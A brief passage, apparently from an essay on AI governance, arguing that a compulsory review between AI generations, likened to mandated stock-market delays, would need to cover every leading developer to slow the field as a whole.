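Governments can also impose speed limits directly, and Sandberg gives the example of compulsory delays on stock markets. A compulsory review between generations of AI would work the same way, but it would have to cover every leading developer, because a review that applied to only one company would slow that company but not its rivals.
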